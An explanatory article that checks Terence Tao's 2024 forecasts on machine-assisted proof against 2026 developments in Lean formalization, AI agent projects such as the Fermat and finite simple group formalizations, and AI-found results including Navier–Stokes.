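# Terence Tao's "Machine Assisted Proof": his 2024 forecasts for mathematics and how they fared

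## The 2024 lecture, the article and what they predicted

"Machine-Assisted Proof" is a survey article by the mathematician Terence Tao about how computers can help people find, check and write up proofs. It began as a lecture in January 2024 and came out in print a year later. Most of it describes tools that already existed, but Tao also makes about half a dozen predictions of how those tools will change research.

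Tao, born in Adelaide in 1975, is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. By 2024, according to Kevin Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), he was the most prominent public voice for machine-assisted mathematics. Some of his ideas predate the current AI boom. On a panel of prizewinners in November 2014, he predicted that mathematicians might one day work together in projects of hundreds of people, and that computers might check the results instead of human referees. Hartnett reports that the moderator and the other laureates found this preposterous.

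### The texts and their dates

The lecture belonged to a series that dates to 1896. The programme, *American Mathematical Society Colloquium Lectures* (2024), lists "Machine Assisted Proof" as the first of three talks by Tao at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in San Francisco, on the afternoon of 3 January 2024. (The other two were about tilings and multiplicative functions.) The abstract described a survey and some speculation about "the future roles of machine assistance in mathematics". Tao had already given a talk with a near-identical abstract, *Machine Assisted Proofs* (2023), at the mathematics institute SLMath the previous April.

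The manuscript of Tao's *Machine assisted proof* (2024) is dated 8 June 2024. The Notices of the American Mathematical Society published it as *Machine-Assisted Proof* in January 2025 (volume 72, issue 1). The mathematician Michael Harris, who criticised the article in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner for not discussing the tech industry, quotes two of the forecasts from the printed version in *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*. Both match the manuscript word for word.

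Harris also collected some early reactions, including a Twitter user's verdict that the article was "out of date before it even turned Jan". The complaint has some merit. Of the 20 works in the manuscript's reference list, 12 date from 2021 or later, including seven from 2023, and the newest is from January 2024. Many of the examples come from a workshop Tao helped organise in February 2023. The language model he writes about throughout is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. So the forecasts date from around the end of 2023, although the cover date is 2025.

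### Three kinds of tool

A proof assistant is a programming language for stating theorems and writing their proofs, together with a program that checks them. The code compiles only if every logical step is valid. Prototypes have existed since the 1970s, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *Computer proof assistants and mathematics* (2025), but they became usable for modern research mathematics only in this century. Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalization. Tao mentions the proof assistants Coq, Isabelle and Lean, and uses Lean himself.

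Formalization is slow mainly because a proof assistant requires details that no mathematician would bother to write down. To write *a* to the power *b* in Lean, the user must specify whether *a* and *b* are natural, real or complex numbers, since exponentiation means something slightly different in each case (the difference matters for zero to the power zero). Mathematicians also treat the product of three sets as the same object whether they multiply the first two sets first or the last two. In most formal systems these are different objects, and somebody has to prove that they correspond and carry statements across from one to the other. Tao writes that, as a result, the "obvious" parts of an argument often take longer to formalize than the important ones.

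Machine learning covers many methods for training a computer on data until it can make good predictions. Usually the thing being trained is a neural network, a function composed of many simpler ones, and the training adjusts it to reduce some measure of error. These networks can help mathematicians, although their predictions come with no guarantee and it is hard to get an explanation out of them. Tao's best example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians attach various quantities to a knot, and one of them, the signature, comes from a different branch of mathematics than the hyperbolic invariants, which describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In 2021 Alex Davies and three colleagues trained a network on nearly two million catalogued knots and a million random ones, and it learned to predict the signature from about two dozen hyperbolic invariants with high accuracy.

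From that they knew a relationship existed, but not what it was. They then measured how strongly each input influenced the network's prediction and found that only three mattered much, so they knew where to look for a formula. Plotting the signature against those three suggested one. Further numerical tests showed that it was false but pointed to a corrected version, which they proved in the ordinary way, without the network.

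Large language models are also a kind of machine learning, trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Their output can be fluent and even inventive, but it can also be hallucination, plausible-looking text that is false. One of Tao's examples, from a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, is the sum 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. GPT-4 answered 120, then justified this with a calculation that came to 92, the right answer. When questioned, it called the 120 a typo. The same study documents a complete and correct GPT-4 proof of a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the lecture, Tao warned that this was an extremely cherry-picked case.

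### Letting one tool cover for another

Tao was most interested in combining these tools, "with one tool counteracting the weaknesses of another". A language model will quickly produce an answer to any request, but the answer is unreliable. A proof assistant is about as reliable as anything in mathematics, but it needs long, pedantic input that people find tedious to write. It seems natural to have the language model write that input and the proof assistant check it.

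In practice, somebody states a claim in Lean, the language model writes a proof, also in Lean, and the checker runs it. If the code doesn't compile, the error messages go back to the model, which tries again until a version passes or the attempt is abandoned. A hallucinated step wastes only computing time, because the checker rejects it. At the start of 2024 the method worked for short proofs of simple statements, which Tao put in the lecture at roughly the level of undergraduate homework. Small routine steps often hold up a formalization project, so a model that could do only those would still save a lot of human labour.

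The checker need not be a proof assistant. Tao also cites work from December 2023 in which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked for better examples in certain combinatorics problems. They asked a language model for a program that would construct an example, rather than for the example itself, then ran the program, scored the result and fed it back to the model as a prompt to improve. Some of the resulting examples beat the best that humans had found.

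Tao acknowledges in a parenthesis that a proof assistant guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. The statement may not mean what the mathematician had in mind, because a definition may be subtly off. Tao considers this unlikely, "especially if the formal proof tracks the human written proof closely". That is fair for the projects he had seen, where people wrote the definitions and followed a paper line by line, but it is less reassuring as the language model takes over more of the definitions and statements.

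### The forecasts

The table collects the predictions scattered through the article, with Tao's words for how likely each one was and when it might happen. He uses "de Bruijn factor", which appears in the second row, to mean the difficulty of writing a correct formal proof divided by the difficulty of writing a correct informal one.

| Forecast | How likely | When | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising demonstrations of new ways to do research, with AI as a "valuable assistant" and not an autonomous solver | "we should expect" | "in the near future" | The second half is: autonomous solutions of hard problems would count against it |
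| The de Bruijn factor drops from about 20 to below one | "no fundamental obstacle" | No date | Yes, once people agree how to measure difficulty |
| Large collaborations become commonplace, some of them run by "project managers" | "may" | "In time" | Partly; "commonplace" has no threshold |
| Software proves routine estimates, and later finds the best available estimate by itself | "conceivable"; for the harder version, "no reason why" not | "as technology advances" | Yes, by demonstration |
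| Mathematicians study hundreds of equations at once | "may be able to" | "in the future" | Yes, by counting |
| A conversation with an AI produces the first draft of a paper, complete with formal verification | "one could hope" | "eventually" | Yes, by demonstration |

An "estimate" is an upper bound on a quantity that can't be computed exactly, typically an integral containing an unknown function. Proofs of estimates fill pages of papers on partial differential equations, which describe things like fluids and waves. Mathematicians combine standard inequalities to reach the desired bound. Hölder's inequality, for instance, bounds the integral of a product of two functions by the product of their sizes. The work is routine and prone to sign errors, referees dislike checking it, and readers learn very little from it. Tao would replace those pages with a link to a machine-checkable certificate.

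A precedent in combinatorics dates from 2016, when Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a SAT solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*²). A SAT solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. One can divide the numbers from 1 to 7824 into two classes so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, but this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7825. The certificate proving the impossibility came to 200 terabytes before compression.

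The forecasts also depend on one another. Tao writes that formalization has to become more efficient before the large collaborations are possible, because their organisers would split a proof into precisely stated pieces (a "blueprint") and rely on the proof assistant, not on personal trust, to check strangers' contributions. The forecast about studying hundreds of equations similarly depends on automated estimates. A mathematician would work out the full argument for one equation, and AI tools would adapt it to related ones, asking the mathematician whenever the extension wasn't routine. If explaining a result to an AI produced both the paper and the formal proof, the de Bruijn factor would presumably already be near or below one.

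Tao's forecasts are hard to check because he attaches no probabilities and hardly any dates. "No fundamental obstacle" is a claim about what is possible, so it can come true, but it is very hard to see how it could fail. If the factor were still at 15 in 2040, Tao could say that the obstacles had turned out to be practical ones. The words "in time" and "eventually" also make his forecasts hard to refute. Even the one forecast with a number is hard to test, because difficulty has no standard unit. Hours of human work would be the obvious choice, but AI can also reduce the hours needed for the informal proof, so the ratio might barely change even if both the formal and informal proofs took far less time.

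Tao's first forecast is the one that events could most easily contradict, because it also names something he did not expect. He wrote that mathematicians would soon have an assistant that would suggest ideas, catch errors, search the literature and check routine cases while humans explored the high-level concepts, "not the science-fiction conception of a superintelligent AI" that solves complex problems autonomously. The meaning of "superintelligent" and the timeframe are open to dispute, but the forecast divides the work between humans and AI clearly enough to compare with what happened.

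### What the interview added

Tao was more willing to commit himself in an interview with the journalist Christoph Drösser, which Scientific American published as *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’* on 8 June 2024, the same date as the manuscript. The interview had first appeared in the magazine's German sister publication, Spektrum der Wissenschaft. "I think in three years AI will become useful for mathematicians," Tao said. This is the nearest thing to a deadline in any of these texts, and three years from publication is June 2027. He described a "great co-pilot" that could fill in a step the mathematician believed but couldn't quite prove.

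Tao was responding to a bolder forecast by Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI. When Drösser talked to them, they expected mathematics to be "solved" in two to three years, meaning that machines would be better than any human at finding proofs. Tao disagreed and called their time frame "maybe a little bit aggressive". In comments that Harris collected when the article came out, Szegedy describes Tao as knowledgeable and forward-looking but out of touch with what was coming. He gives 2026 as his date for a superhuman AI mathematician, moved up from about 2029.

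Tao told Scientific American that it was often smarter to wait to formalize a proof until doing so took twice as long as the conventional way instead of ten times. (The article gives the current figure as 20 times and the lecture as 10 to 20, so the starting point is rather loose.) He also gave more detail on how a paper could be written by conversation. The mathematician would explain the proof to "some GPT", which would formalize it along the way and, if everything checked out, return a typeset paper and a Lean proof and offer to submit them to a journal. Tao compared present-day mathematicians to craftsmen painting one wooden doll at a time, and expected that with AI they would prove hundreds or thousands of theorems at once, with humans directing the work.

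Tao was much more cautious about big theorems. He could imagine 20 people and a number of AIs each proving small parts of one and gradually joining them up, but thought it would be "many years before that's even possible". Attacking a famous conjecture requires breaking it into easier pieces, and he saw no sign that AI was better at this than people. He called AI's suggestions of connections between fields "almost worse than random", with perhaps one in ten interesting and the rest rubbish. He said humans would go on "driving, at least for now", though "maybe in 50 years things will be different".

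Tao made a large exception to all of this, saying that machines might still come to outdo humans at proofs if there were "another major breakthrough in AI". He had made the same reservation in San Francisco in January, when an audience member asked whether the intuitive part of mathematics, coming up with the idea for a proof, could be automated in the near future. He said no, because language models produced ideas but couldn't tell the good ones from the bad, and he didn't expect that to change soon without a breakthrough. He didn't say on either occasion what would qualify as one.

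## The falling cost of computer-checked proofs

Most of Tao's forecasts depend on formalization becoming much less laborious. In his judgement, it took too much human labour at the start of 2024 for mathematicians to formalize a significant fraction of new papers as they appeared.

### Why formalization was slow

The product of three sets, mentioned earlier, shows what made formalizing proofs laborious. A mathematician who picks *a*, *b* and *c* from three sets just writes (*a*, *b*, *c*). In a proof assistant, this can be the pair ((*a*, *b*), *c*), whose first entry is itself a pair, the pair (*a*, (*b*, *c*)), or a function that maps 1 to *a*, 2 to *b* and 3 to *c*. Converting between these forms isn't hard, but a long proof needs a great many such steps.

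Tao gives figures for three large projects. In 2003 Thomas Hales set out to formalize his and Samuel Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls in space. He expected this to take 20 years, but he and 21 others finished in 11. Peter Scholze launched the "liquid tensor experiment" to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved in a new field called condensed mathematics. A large collaboration took about 18 months to formalize the ten-page proof. Tao led the third project, on a proof of Marton's conjecture (also called PFR, for polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa) that he had just found with three co-authors. About 20 people formalized the 33-page proof in three weeks.

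A proof's page count is a poor guide to the effort of formalizing it. The liquid tensor proof relied on an enormous amount of prerequisite material, while the PFR proof was largely self-contained. Later projects can also reuse basic results that earlier ones added to a shared library, such as Lean's Mathlib.

### The de Bruijn factor

Tao estimated that the de Bruijn factor, which he used to mean the ratio of formal to informal difficulty, was about 20. At that ratio, a proof that takes one week to write takes about 20 weeks to formalize. If the factor fell to one half, the formal version would take half a week, and a mathematician in a hurry would write the formal version first. This is why Tao thought a factor below one would be "transformative to our field".

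If all 20 people on the PFR project had worked full time, which is unlikely, they would have done 60 weeks of work in total. If formalizing a proof takes 20 times as long as writing it, the 33 pages would have taken about three weeks to write, which seems plausible.

The factor is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed an early proof-checking language in the late 1960s. In its older sense, it compares the lengths of the two texts, not the effort of writing them. Longer code usually takes people longer to write, but an AI model can reduce the effort while increasing the length, for example by producing a thousand clumsy lines in a minute.

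### The loop and what later systems added

Tao expected much of the saving to come from a loop in which a language model writes Lean code and corrects it using the checker's error messages. Suppose the model has to prove something about (*a*, (*b*, *c*)) and applies a library theorem about ((*a*, *b*), *c*). The code does not compile, and Lean returns an error message with the line number, the kind of object required and the kind supplied. The model adds a conversion between the two and tries again. The code may fail again, this time because the model has invented the name of a theorem, and Lean reports that error too.

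This works when the statement is short enough for a model to prove in one go. A major theorem needs thousands of intermediate statements, and somebody has to choose them, keep track of them and make sure they are true. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 when it set dozens of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In its September announcement, Anthropic reported that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

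They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform by Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, and his collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind it, says its central idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and other agents can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files so many agents can compile their work at the same time. It also stores a plain-language description of every statement, which helps agents find and reuse what others have proved.

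The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) says that this caught several false statements early. It also shows that the agents badly underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished it that evening.

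Tao had thought the loop would benefit from models trained specifically on formal proofs. Anthropic describes the model it used as general-purpose.

### What happened in 2026

Tao saw the change in one of his own projects, the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN), run by a mathematics institute at UCLA. Analytic number theory uses many estimates, such as how many primes lie below a given number, and checking their numerical constants is tedious. The project is moving this work into Lean as a network of results that people can keep up to date. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, Tao wrote on the social network Mathstodon on 21 June 2026 that AI was now finishing almost every formalization task he issued within hours. Only weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for the same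 tasks.

Kevin Buzzard had a similar experience that month. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, describes how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered a model through the complete formalization of an AI-found counterexample. This required global class field theory, a large body of early twentieth-century number theory. As recently as 2025, Buzzard had considered formalizing that theory a "fantasy". The model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million.

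Fermat's Last Theorem is the best test because Tao's article includes a forecast for it. Buzzard had just announced a project to formalize the proof, which he estimated would take at least five years. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof in 11 days.

The two projects had different goals, though. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard compares his target to formalizing the roughly 150 pages of papers by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor that completed the proof, without the works they cite. In his September blog post, quoted in a Hacker News thread (jlebar, 2026), he says he had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He had also promised to contribute basic number theory to Mathlib and to create a document for exploring the modern proof. Anthropic did neither of these, and its agents followed an exposition from 1995, as Buzzard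 points out in his Xena post *FLT* (2026). But they proved everything down to the axioms, including special cases of the deep older theorems that Buzzard was allowed to assume.

Anthropic formalized more than Buzzard had planned to in five years, but its agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that this took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The agents coordinated through an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks and shared notes. The 28.7 hours can't be fairly compared with the 11 days, because Anthropic gave the agents a big head start: a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones) and 47 lemmas already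 proved in the first run.

The classification of finite simple groups was a larger job. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, roughly 15,000 pages in all. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents through a formalization in 24 days. They resolved 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, in addition to many typographical errors and missing hypotheses. For one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, they found an issue in a published argument and took another route. It would be hard to do this by translating the text line by line, so the agents and staff must have done some mathematics themselves.

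### Is the factor below one?

Nobody seems to have timed mathematicians writing the same proofs both conventionally and in computer-checkable form, so any comparison depends on what one counts.

In human time, the factor appears to be below one for these projects. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked on every one of the 24 days, they would have spent 744 days, or one day for every 20 pages of the original proof. Mathematicians don't write correct research papers anywhere near that fast, even when they already know the argument. The 24 days may leave out some of the preparation, but it would take a lot to change the answer. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the people involved wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Otherwise they offered encouragement and occasionally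 set a priority ("push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon"). Tao's definition also asks for a *correct* informal proof, which can take a long time to produce. Two months into the checking of Wiles's first version, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it.

Elapsed time is less clear. When OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, they took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to the company's account as quoted by Simon Willison (2026). The ratio is about 0.2, but the 88 hours went mostly into discovering the proof, and Tao's factor is about writing one. In July, a correspondent sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated counterexample to an old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard replied that he didn't read AI-generated informal mathematics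 and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. Most people would need more than four hours to write 12 careful pages, but an AI can write them much faster, so the factor could still be above one if AI does both jobs.

The costs are hard to compare in money, even for Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026) calculates that the run's six billion output tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes) would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Buzzard's grant was £1 million. The rerun used a third as many tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at the price of $40 per million given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither figure includes the text that the models had to read. These sums are cheap compared with a five-year project, but may not be compared with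 writing out a 129-page proof that one already understands, which is closer to what the factor measures.

The older version of the factor, which compares text length, is still above one. The Grothendieck counterexample has 1,076 lines of Lean for 12 pages, or about 90 lines a page. The classification has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 a page. A printed page has perhaps 40 lines, so the formal text is roughly twice as long as the printed proof for the counterexample and 70 times as long for the classification. AI can also shorten its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so early versions are evidently much longer than they need to be.

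### Whether the statement is right

A proof assistant guarantees only the formal statement, so somebody still has to read that statement. Buzzard did this for the Grothendieck counterexample in less than five minutes, including compiling the file. The statement used only concepts that Mathlib already defined, so he could trust that its terms had their usual mathematical meanings. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program compared Anthropic's statement with the one in Mathlib and confirmed that they matched.

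In cases like these, the 13 million lines behind the statement can contain odd definitions without affecting the conclusion. If an agent defines an intermediate object wrongly, its lemmas may be useless, but they can't make Lean accept a false final theorem whose own terms are sound. The risk is greater when the final statement needs new definitions. The classification has to describe sixteen infinite families of groups of one type and 26 exceptional groups, so a human has much more to read and get wrong than in a sentence about *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ.

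Computer-checked proofs also require trust in the checker. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presented a fake proof, a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept. The company had found an operation on text for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers. That created a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The bug lay outside the kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the fake proof would also have seen an extra one, which amounts to assuming that the compiler is correct.

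Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it passed two independent external checkers. Buzzard compiled the code himself and had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, all harmless. A hidden error or trick in the proof therefore seems very unlikely.

### Whether anyone can use the code

The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In his June post Tao complained that AI-written proofs ran hundreds of lines longer than human ones, with redundant passages and badly chosen levels of abstraction. Reading and organizing them had become the new bottleneck. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* also describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Anthropic's coding tool had formalized. The natural lemma was that *A* equals *B*, but the tool had proved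 only that *B* is zero whenever *A* is. That was enough for the task, but nobody could reuse it elsewhere. The tool had also invented new names for things the library already contained.

Anthropic says that its Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard found that the code takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. Mathlib's reviewers are also reluctant to look at AI-written submissions, most of which are poor. According to The Next Web, they already had more than 600 active submissions of all kinds in the queue.

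How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. A certificate that a theorem is true only has to compile, so it can be ugly. A library has to let other people (or agents) build on it for years while Lean and Mathlib change. Some evidence suggests that AI-written code can do this too. Buzzard concluded from the Fermat proof, which has many layers, that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". In November 2026 Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026), a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The company presents it as an integrated, reusable library, with tags that link each Lean declaration to the original text. It is too early to tell whether mathematicians who had no part in writing it will find it pleasant to use.

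### Automated estimates and verified drafts

The easier version of Tao's forecast about estimates was that software would prove the routine ones. IEANTN comes close to this, since AI now formalizes number-theoretic estimates within hours. Tao's own example was partial differential equations, where OpenAI has formalized its entire Navier–Stokes result in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). The technology for the easier version seems to exist, but replacing pages of calculation with a link to a certificate would also require journals and readers to change their habits.

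IEANTN's contributors already know which bounds they want to verify, so the project doesn't test the harder version, in which the software finds the best estimate itself. An AI that can solve research problems can presumably also look for good estimates, but finding the best one that a given set of methods allows is a more specific task, and proving one strong result doesn't show that an AI can do it.

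The forecast of formally verified first drafts has proved more accurate. Willison reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had published ten new results with a repository of Lean formalizations. Anthropic now expects it to become common for each human-readable write-up to come with a formal proof. In these cases the AI also did much or all of the mathematics, whereas Tao had imagined a mathematician explaining the result to the AI.

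Buzzard's experience was closer to the conversation Tao had in mind. For his own Fermat project he wanted a Lean development of the theory of finite flat group schemes, so he had two language models write an exposition from some classic papers. He then passed it to Logos, whose formalization tool he was trying out at a workshop. In 2014, as Hartnett recounts, Tao had imagined that software converting a paper into formal language would sometimes stop with an error because it couldn't determine how the author had derived a step. Buzzard got a more useful reply, which identified a false claim in the document and gave an explicit counterexample. He had read the passage without noticing the error.

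## AI as an assistant or as an independent problem solver

Tao expected AI to do work such as formalizing other people's proofs and finding mistakes in them. He did not expect it to solve hard problems by itself in the near future, and his experience with GPT-4 gave him good reasons for that view.

### What GPT-4 could do for Tao

The wrong sum described earlier showed that GPT-4 couldn't be trusted with arithmetic. Tao also tested whether it could identify Cramér's theorem from a description that left out the usual keywords. The theorem gives the rate at which unlikely averages become rarer as the sample grows. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin *n* times, the probability of at least 60% heads shrinks exponentially with *n*. The rate is the largest possible value of 0.6*t* − Λ(*t*), where Λ(*t*) = log E[e^(*tX*)], *X* is the result of a single toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and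 E means the average value. Tao reports that GPT-4 replied with mathematical nonsense, but that the reply did mention Λ, the key function in the theorem.

Tao had more luck when he asked GPT-4 how to prove a combinatorial identity. Most of its suggestions were things he had already considered, or generic advice such as simplifying the expressions. But it also suggested generating functions, which turn a sequence of numbers into the coefficients of a power series so that one can do algebra on the whole sequence at once. Tao had overlooked this method, and it solved the problem fairly readily. He thought the same list would have been little use to a novice, who couldn't have told the good suggestion from the others.

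GitHub Copilot, which completes partly written code and text, was good at continuing a pattern. Once, after Tao had split an integral into three parts and estimated the first, Copilot correctly estimated the second. It also suggested several sentences of "Machine Assisted Proof". In all these cases, an expert was there to discard bad output, and Tao's forecast made sense as long as AI still needed an expert to do this.

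### The knot study as a model of assistance

The knot study had a similar division of labour. Its network's predictions depended on three invariants: a real number λ (the longitudinal translation) and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ (the meridional translation). Davies and his colleagues combined these into the slope, the real part of λ/μ. They conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by at most a constant times the knot's hyperbolic volume, plus another constant.

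This turned out to be false. The theorem they eventually proved is |2σ − slope| ≤ *c* · vol · inj⁻³, where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, *c* is a constant and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. The network provided a very good hint, and people worked out the correct inequality and proved it.

Tao thought this would work in many other fields, but it needs a large database in a standard format. Knot theory has one, but the field of partial differential equations doesn't, because mathematicians write the same equation in too many different ways.

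### Two forecasts for 2026

In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, a 2023 essay for a Microsoft collection, Tao expected "2026-level AI" to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research, if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof checkers and internet search. This seems bolder than the assistant in the article, because a co-author contributes ideas. Szegedy, the xAI co-founder, was bolder still and forecast a superhuman AI mathematician by 2026.

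In January 2026 AI solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. It is one of the many questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Kevin Barreto put the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, produced a proof in Lean. The proof came from the AI, though people had to work out what Erdős had meant and gave some feedback after a first attempt.

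The unit distance problem was much better known. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample. AI also generated the counterexample to Grothendieck's question that Buzzard received in July. By then such results were appearing in many areas of mathematics, mostly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

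### Neural networks and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids with friction flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a "blowup"). Tao wrote in the article that this problem was still "out of reach". He mentioned it while describing a neural-network method that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and three colleagues published in 2023 for studying simpler fluid equations.

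The method looks for a self-similar blowup, in which the flow keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up. Such a flow has the form *u*(*x*, *t*) = (*T* − *t*)^(−*a*) *U*(*x*/(*T* − *t*)^*b*), where *T* is the time of the blowup and *a* and *b* are positive. Substituting this into the original equation eliminates time and leaves a simpler equation for the profile *U*. Nobody seems to have an exact formula for *U*, so a neural network learns an approximate one. The network takes a position and returns a value for *U*. Training reduces a loss that measures how badly the result violates the equation and its boundary conditions.

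A small loss does not prove that an exact solution exists. Someone still has to show, for example with a fixed-point theorem, that there is one close to the approximate solution. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had proved blowup for the same equation at about the same time with more traditional numerical methods. Tao imagined combining the two approaches. A mathematician would propose the form of the blowup, a network would find an approximate solution, and traditional numerical methods would refine it until a rigorous proof was possible.

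By June 2026, mathematicians had begun to name Navier–Stokes as the next Millennium problem to be solved, according to the science reporter Joseph Howlett (2026) in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*. Experts had previously told him that a solution was centuries away.

### How the 2026 proofs worked

The proofs came from a different approach. Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years studying flows with an external force, without using computers. The equation has the form *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* is the force. It is easy to choose a flow that blows up and define *f* as *N*(*u*), but then the force normally blows up too, and the prize problem requires a smooth force.

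They built the flow in layers, as Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) explains. Each step adds a small correction that varies more rapidly in space than the one before. The correction to the flow has to be relatively large while the matching correction to the force stays tiny, so that in the limit the flow blows up and the force doesn't. This is very demanding because the *m*-th derivative of a wave with amplitude *A* and frequency *k* has size about *Ak*^*m*, so for the force to be smooth, the amplitudes of its layers must shrink faster than any power of their frequency grows. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with a rough force.

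Buckmaster took up their approach about a year before the announcements, with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and several language models. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when, as Scientific American reports, they proved that the Euler equations blow up, this time with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but it passed Lean's check a week later. This is quite close to the co-author Tao predicted in 2023, although it was Lean's check that made the proof trustworthy.

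OpenAI's mathematicians left much more to the AI. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that they started agents on every open Millennium problem on 1 September, with some easier problems alongside. About 100 agents solved one of these, a blowup of the Euler equations with no external force, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best insights and pass them around. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, at a cost that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put at several million dollars. (Bubeck also led the 2023 study that recorded GPT-4's wrong sum.)

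The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. It starts from a fluid at rest, and its energy stays finite even as its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI says people chose the problems, decided where to put the computing power and circulated the agents' own results, but supplied none of the mathematical ideas. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called those two the heroes of the story.

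### Whether it was the right problem

Fefferman's description allows four answers. A proof of A or B would show that flows without an external force always stay smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that a flow can break down, with a smooth external force allowed. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, so they settled the problem as the Clay Institute had posed it.

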